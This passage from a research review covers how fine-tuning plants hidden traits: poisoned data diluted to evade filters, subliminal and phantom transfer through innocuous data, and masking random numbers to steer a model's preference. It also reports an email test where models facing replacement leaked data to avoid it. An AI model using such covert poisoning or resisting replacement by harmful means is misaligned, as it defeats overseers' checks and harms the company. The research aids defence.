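Suppose a developer marks the worst sentence in each of the model's harmful answers and penalises those tokens. The marking may be accurate, since some of the answers contain very clear spans. But the model never trained on sentences like these. Training on code changed something more general, which then produced them. Penalising the sentences would make them less likely in similar conversations, while the general change could still affect conversations the developer didn't test. The correction might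 also generalise, as the bad training did. None of the experiments described here tested span-level penalties on such a model, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

A disposition can also be invisible in ordinary responses. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they added four times as many clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%, but the rate under the normal prompt didn't change.

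Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean examples teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with the special prompt instead of the task. A grader that read only responses to normal prompts would have nothing to mark. A filter that judged each batch of data separately could also pass the cheating examples as harmless, because they had little effect on their own.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

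In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues published the main study in *Nature* in April 2026. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes how they told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then removed any reference to owls and trained another copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful traits passed on in the same way, usually only when teacher and student shared the same underlying model.

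*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect weakened or vanished when the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on almost any data shifts a model's answers to questions about favourites, which is why the comparison with the neutral teacher matters.

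Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how number sequences can carry a preference. For a response r, they measure how much the owl instructions raise its probability:

G = ln P(r | owl instructions) − average of ln P(r | neutral instructions)

If the owl instructions raise the probability of some number from 0.010 to 0.011, that number adds ln 1.1, or about 0.1, to G. A teacher with the owl instructions writes such numbers slightly more often, so G is positive on average, and its average equals the mean KL divergence between the teacher's predictions with the owl instructions and with the neutral ones. A student with the same weights associates the numbers with the owl instructions in the same way. As it learns to write these numbers, it increasingly behaves as if it had the instructions too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*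 supports this explanation by showing that the student learns to add a vector to its activations that resembles the effect of the teacher's instructions.

The drift builds up from very weak signals. An example's G correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the immediate effect of training on it. But when Liu and colleagues sorted examples into ten groups by G and trained a separate student on each, a group's average G correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's drift after 200 steps. Deleting a few of the highest-scoring examples would therefore leave most of the signal in place.

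### Masking numbers that look random

The signal is spread unevenly over the tokens, though. In 2025, Schrodi and colleagues traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. If an owl-loving teacher would continue a list with 384 and a cat-loving one with 391, the token at that position is a divergence token. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), masking these tokens mostly removed the transfer.

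Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further by doing without a teacher. A program generated lists of uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999, which can't contain anyone's preference. Long and Paulo first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all the lists. They then calculated the influence of every number on the model's favourite animal:

influence = (gradient from training on this number) · (gradient that favours "elephant" over other animals)

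A positive influence means that training on the number makes the answer "elephant" more likely. They trained the original model again on the same lists, masking the 27% of numbers with the lowest influence. The share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%. When they masked the 27% with the highest influence, the share fell to about zero. Masking numbers at random left it near 17%.

If we treat each number as pushing the model by +1 or −1, 500 of each cancel out. Masking 270 of the negative ones leaves 230 against 500 positive ones, a total of +270. The message about elephants comes from the choice of which numbers to mask, since the numbers themselves contain none.

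The method also raised the share for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. It barely worked for polar bears, and animals that the model rarely chose, such as snakes, reached only 6 to 8%. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% at one end to 50% at the other. This suggests that influence was spread across the numbers rather than confined to a small group like the divergence tokens.

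No reader could have marked these tokens, because the influential numbers differ between models and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. Scores from the untrained model were much less effective, raising the elephant's share to only about 25 to 28%. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works so well, and the effect was strongest in models that treat a multi-digit number as one token. Still, the result complicates the distinction between local and diffuse failures, because a person reading the training data can't trace the preference to particular tokens, but a method with access to the gradients can identify individual tokens that strengthen or weaken it.

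It also suggests some caution about loss masking, which is otherwise the least disruptive way to treat a marked token. A grader that masks tokens by a consistent rule could change a behaviour that nobody is monitoring. The risk is probably small, since Long and Paulo chose their masks to maximise the effect, and random masks had no effect.

### Phantom transfer

Subliminal learning is more concerning because it isn't limited to number lists and identical models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference can pass between different model families through ordinary-looking answers, and that none of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably stopped it.

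Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used this data in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) to test methods for tracing a trait to its source. They note that language model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the training examples, but that tracing becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset. Their method, GradDiff, could identify the hidden trait without labelled examples. This is encouraging, but the test data include a clean version of the poisoned set, which a developer checking a real dataset would rarely have.

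A model trained on a teacher model's answers doesn't always inherit the teacher's biases. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compared answers to 76 questions on subjects sensitive in China with answers to closely matched questions on other subjects. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher, scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions. Models trained on its answers to financial problems improved at finance but were no more censored than before. The study covers one narrow subject, so it doesn't rule out transfer elsewhere, and it comes from a company that sells such models.

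### Grading a rate instead of a response

Yu and colleagues' comparison also shows how to measure a statistical bias. Any one evasive answer might be ordinary caution, so the bias appears only in the difference between two sets of answers. Similarly, no single choice reveals the bias of the assistant that chose the man in 600 of 1,000 pairs of equally qualified applicants.

The developer has to grade the rate. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error for a fair assistant is about 1.6 percentage points, so a rate of 60% clearly shows bias. With 20 pairs, the same rate is much weaker evidence, because a fair assistant would choose the man at least 12 times in about a quarter of tests.

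Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall rate. An assistant that chose the man for 70% of engineering jobs and 30% of nursing jobs could average 50%. A better test presents each pair of applications twice, swapping the names the second time. The names made no difference if the assistant chooses the same application both times. If it chooses the same name instead, the fault is visible only when the two responses are compared.

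A rate can in principle be turned into a training signal. Let q be the share of men chosen, and let the training objective be to maximize −(q − 0.5)². By the same derivation as for ordinary rewards, each choice of a man scores −2 × (q − 0.5), which is −0.2 when q is 0.6, and each choice of a woman scores 0. The average score is −0.12, so the advantages are −0.08 for men and +0.12 for women. They shrink to zero as q approaches 0.5. Training could apply these advantages only to the tokens that name the chosen applicant. The update for a diffuse failure can therefore be limited to specific tokens, as long as the grade is based on many responses.

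This would be fair only for applicants who are equally qualified; otherwise it could push the model to pass over the better one. It also corrects only one decision, so the model might still suggest a lower salary for the woman, and the developer would have to measure that separately.

Counting helps with training data too. In a later update, Google DeepMind describes training Gemini 3 Flash on examples in which the assistant asked users to clarify vague questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" The researchers therefore had a language model read batches of examples and list recurring patterns, then counted each pattern in a larger sample.

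Deleting the examples that opened with emotional validation lowered the share of such openings in the model's responses only from 26% to 20%. Deleting examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise lowered the share of those openings from 52% to 41%. Filtering had a larger effect here than in most of the OLMo tests, but most of each habit remained.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

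If fine-tuning examples bring out a whole persona, a developer can try to change the persona before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before ordinary fine-tuning on sample conversations. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a text that describes how the model should behave and why.

In one experiment, researchers trained two Llama models on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After training, the first model favoured cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations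 were identical, a grader could not have found the source of this difference in them.

The main test put a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning conversations contained nothing similar. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
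|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The content of the spec also mattered. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

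These improvements are large, but the method has only had limited testing. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that the researchers studied only one form of misalignment and didn't try the method against reinforcement learning. With enough fine-tuning data, training Qwen3-32B on conversations with written reasoning worked about as well without the spec documents, though both results were so close to zero that they were hard to distinguish. In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers adds that the email tests started from models already trained as assistants, whereas the method normally comes before that stage.

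Results with similar methods suggest that the effect may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the model did no better on realistic agent tests than one trained without the documents. The documents told stories about AI and didn't explain the model's own spec, so the result isn't a direct test of Li and colleagues' method. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of training on documents about values disappeared after 5,000 unrelated fine-tuning examples.

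Google DeepMind's researchers adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. After weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities, the documents improved its results on most of their safety tests. The early models could list the intended values when asked but didn't reliably act on them in conversation.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning works on the activations. It finds directions in them that stand for particular concepts, and a person or another model reads the texts in which each direction is most active and decides which concepts are undesirable. Some of those in the tests involved crime, violence or secrets. During fine-tuning, the program removes each chosen direction v from the activations h:

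h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here v has length 1, so h′ contains nothing along that direction. The model has to learn the task without using the concept.

In one test, models were trained on insecure code with the undesirable directions blocked. They still learned to write insecure code, but their misaligned responses to general questions fell by a factor of 18 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 for Mistral Small 24B. Training on fewer insecure examples gave a much worse trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment.

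The method also helped with a bias that was present in every training example. The model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in the training data the right pronoun always matched a stereotype about the person's profession, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the stereotype. Blocking the concepts of gender and profession improved accuracy on sentences that reversed the stereotype. Across this and similar multiple-choice tasks, accuracy sometimes rose from near 0% to near 100%.

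All these tests used faults that researchers already knew how to measure. They didn't cover sycophancy, misleading omissions, or a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, although a method that needs no examples of the bad behaviour would be most useful for these faults. The method depends on finding directions that people can interpret, and it failed on a task where the relevant grammatical concepts were hard to separate. The model may also represent a blocked concept in some other way.

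Liu and colleagues' defence against subliminal learning keeps the model's movement along an unwanted direction within a narrow range. They measure this movement by the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of texts, and add a training penalty that grows with the square of the distance outside the range. This lowered the rate of malicious responses passed on through number sequences from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. However, the developer needs instructions that produce the trait in order to set the direction, so has to know which trait to look for. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier method that blocked selected features to suppress emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour later returned, possibly because the model had developed another internal route to it.
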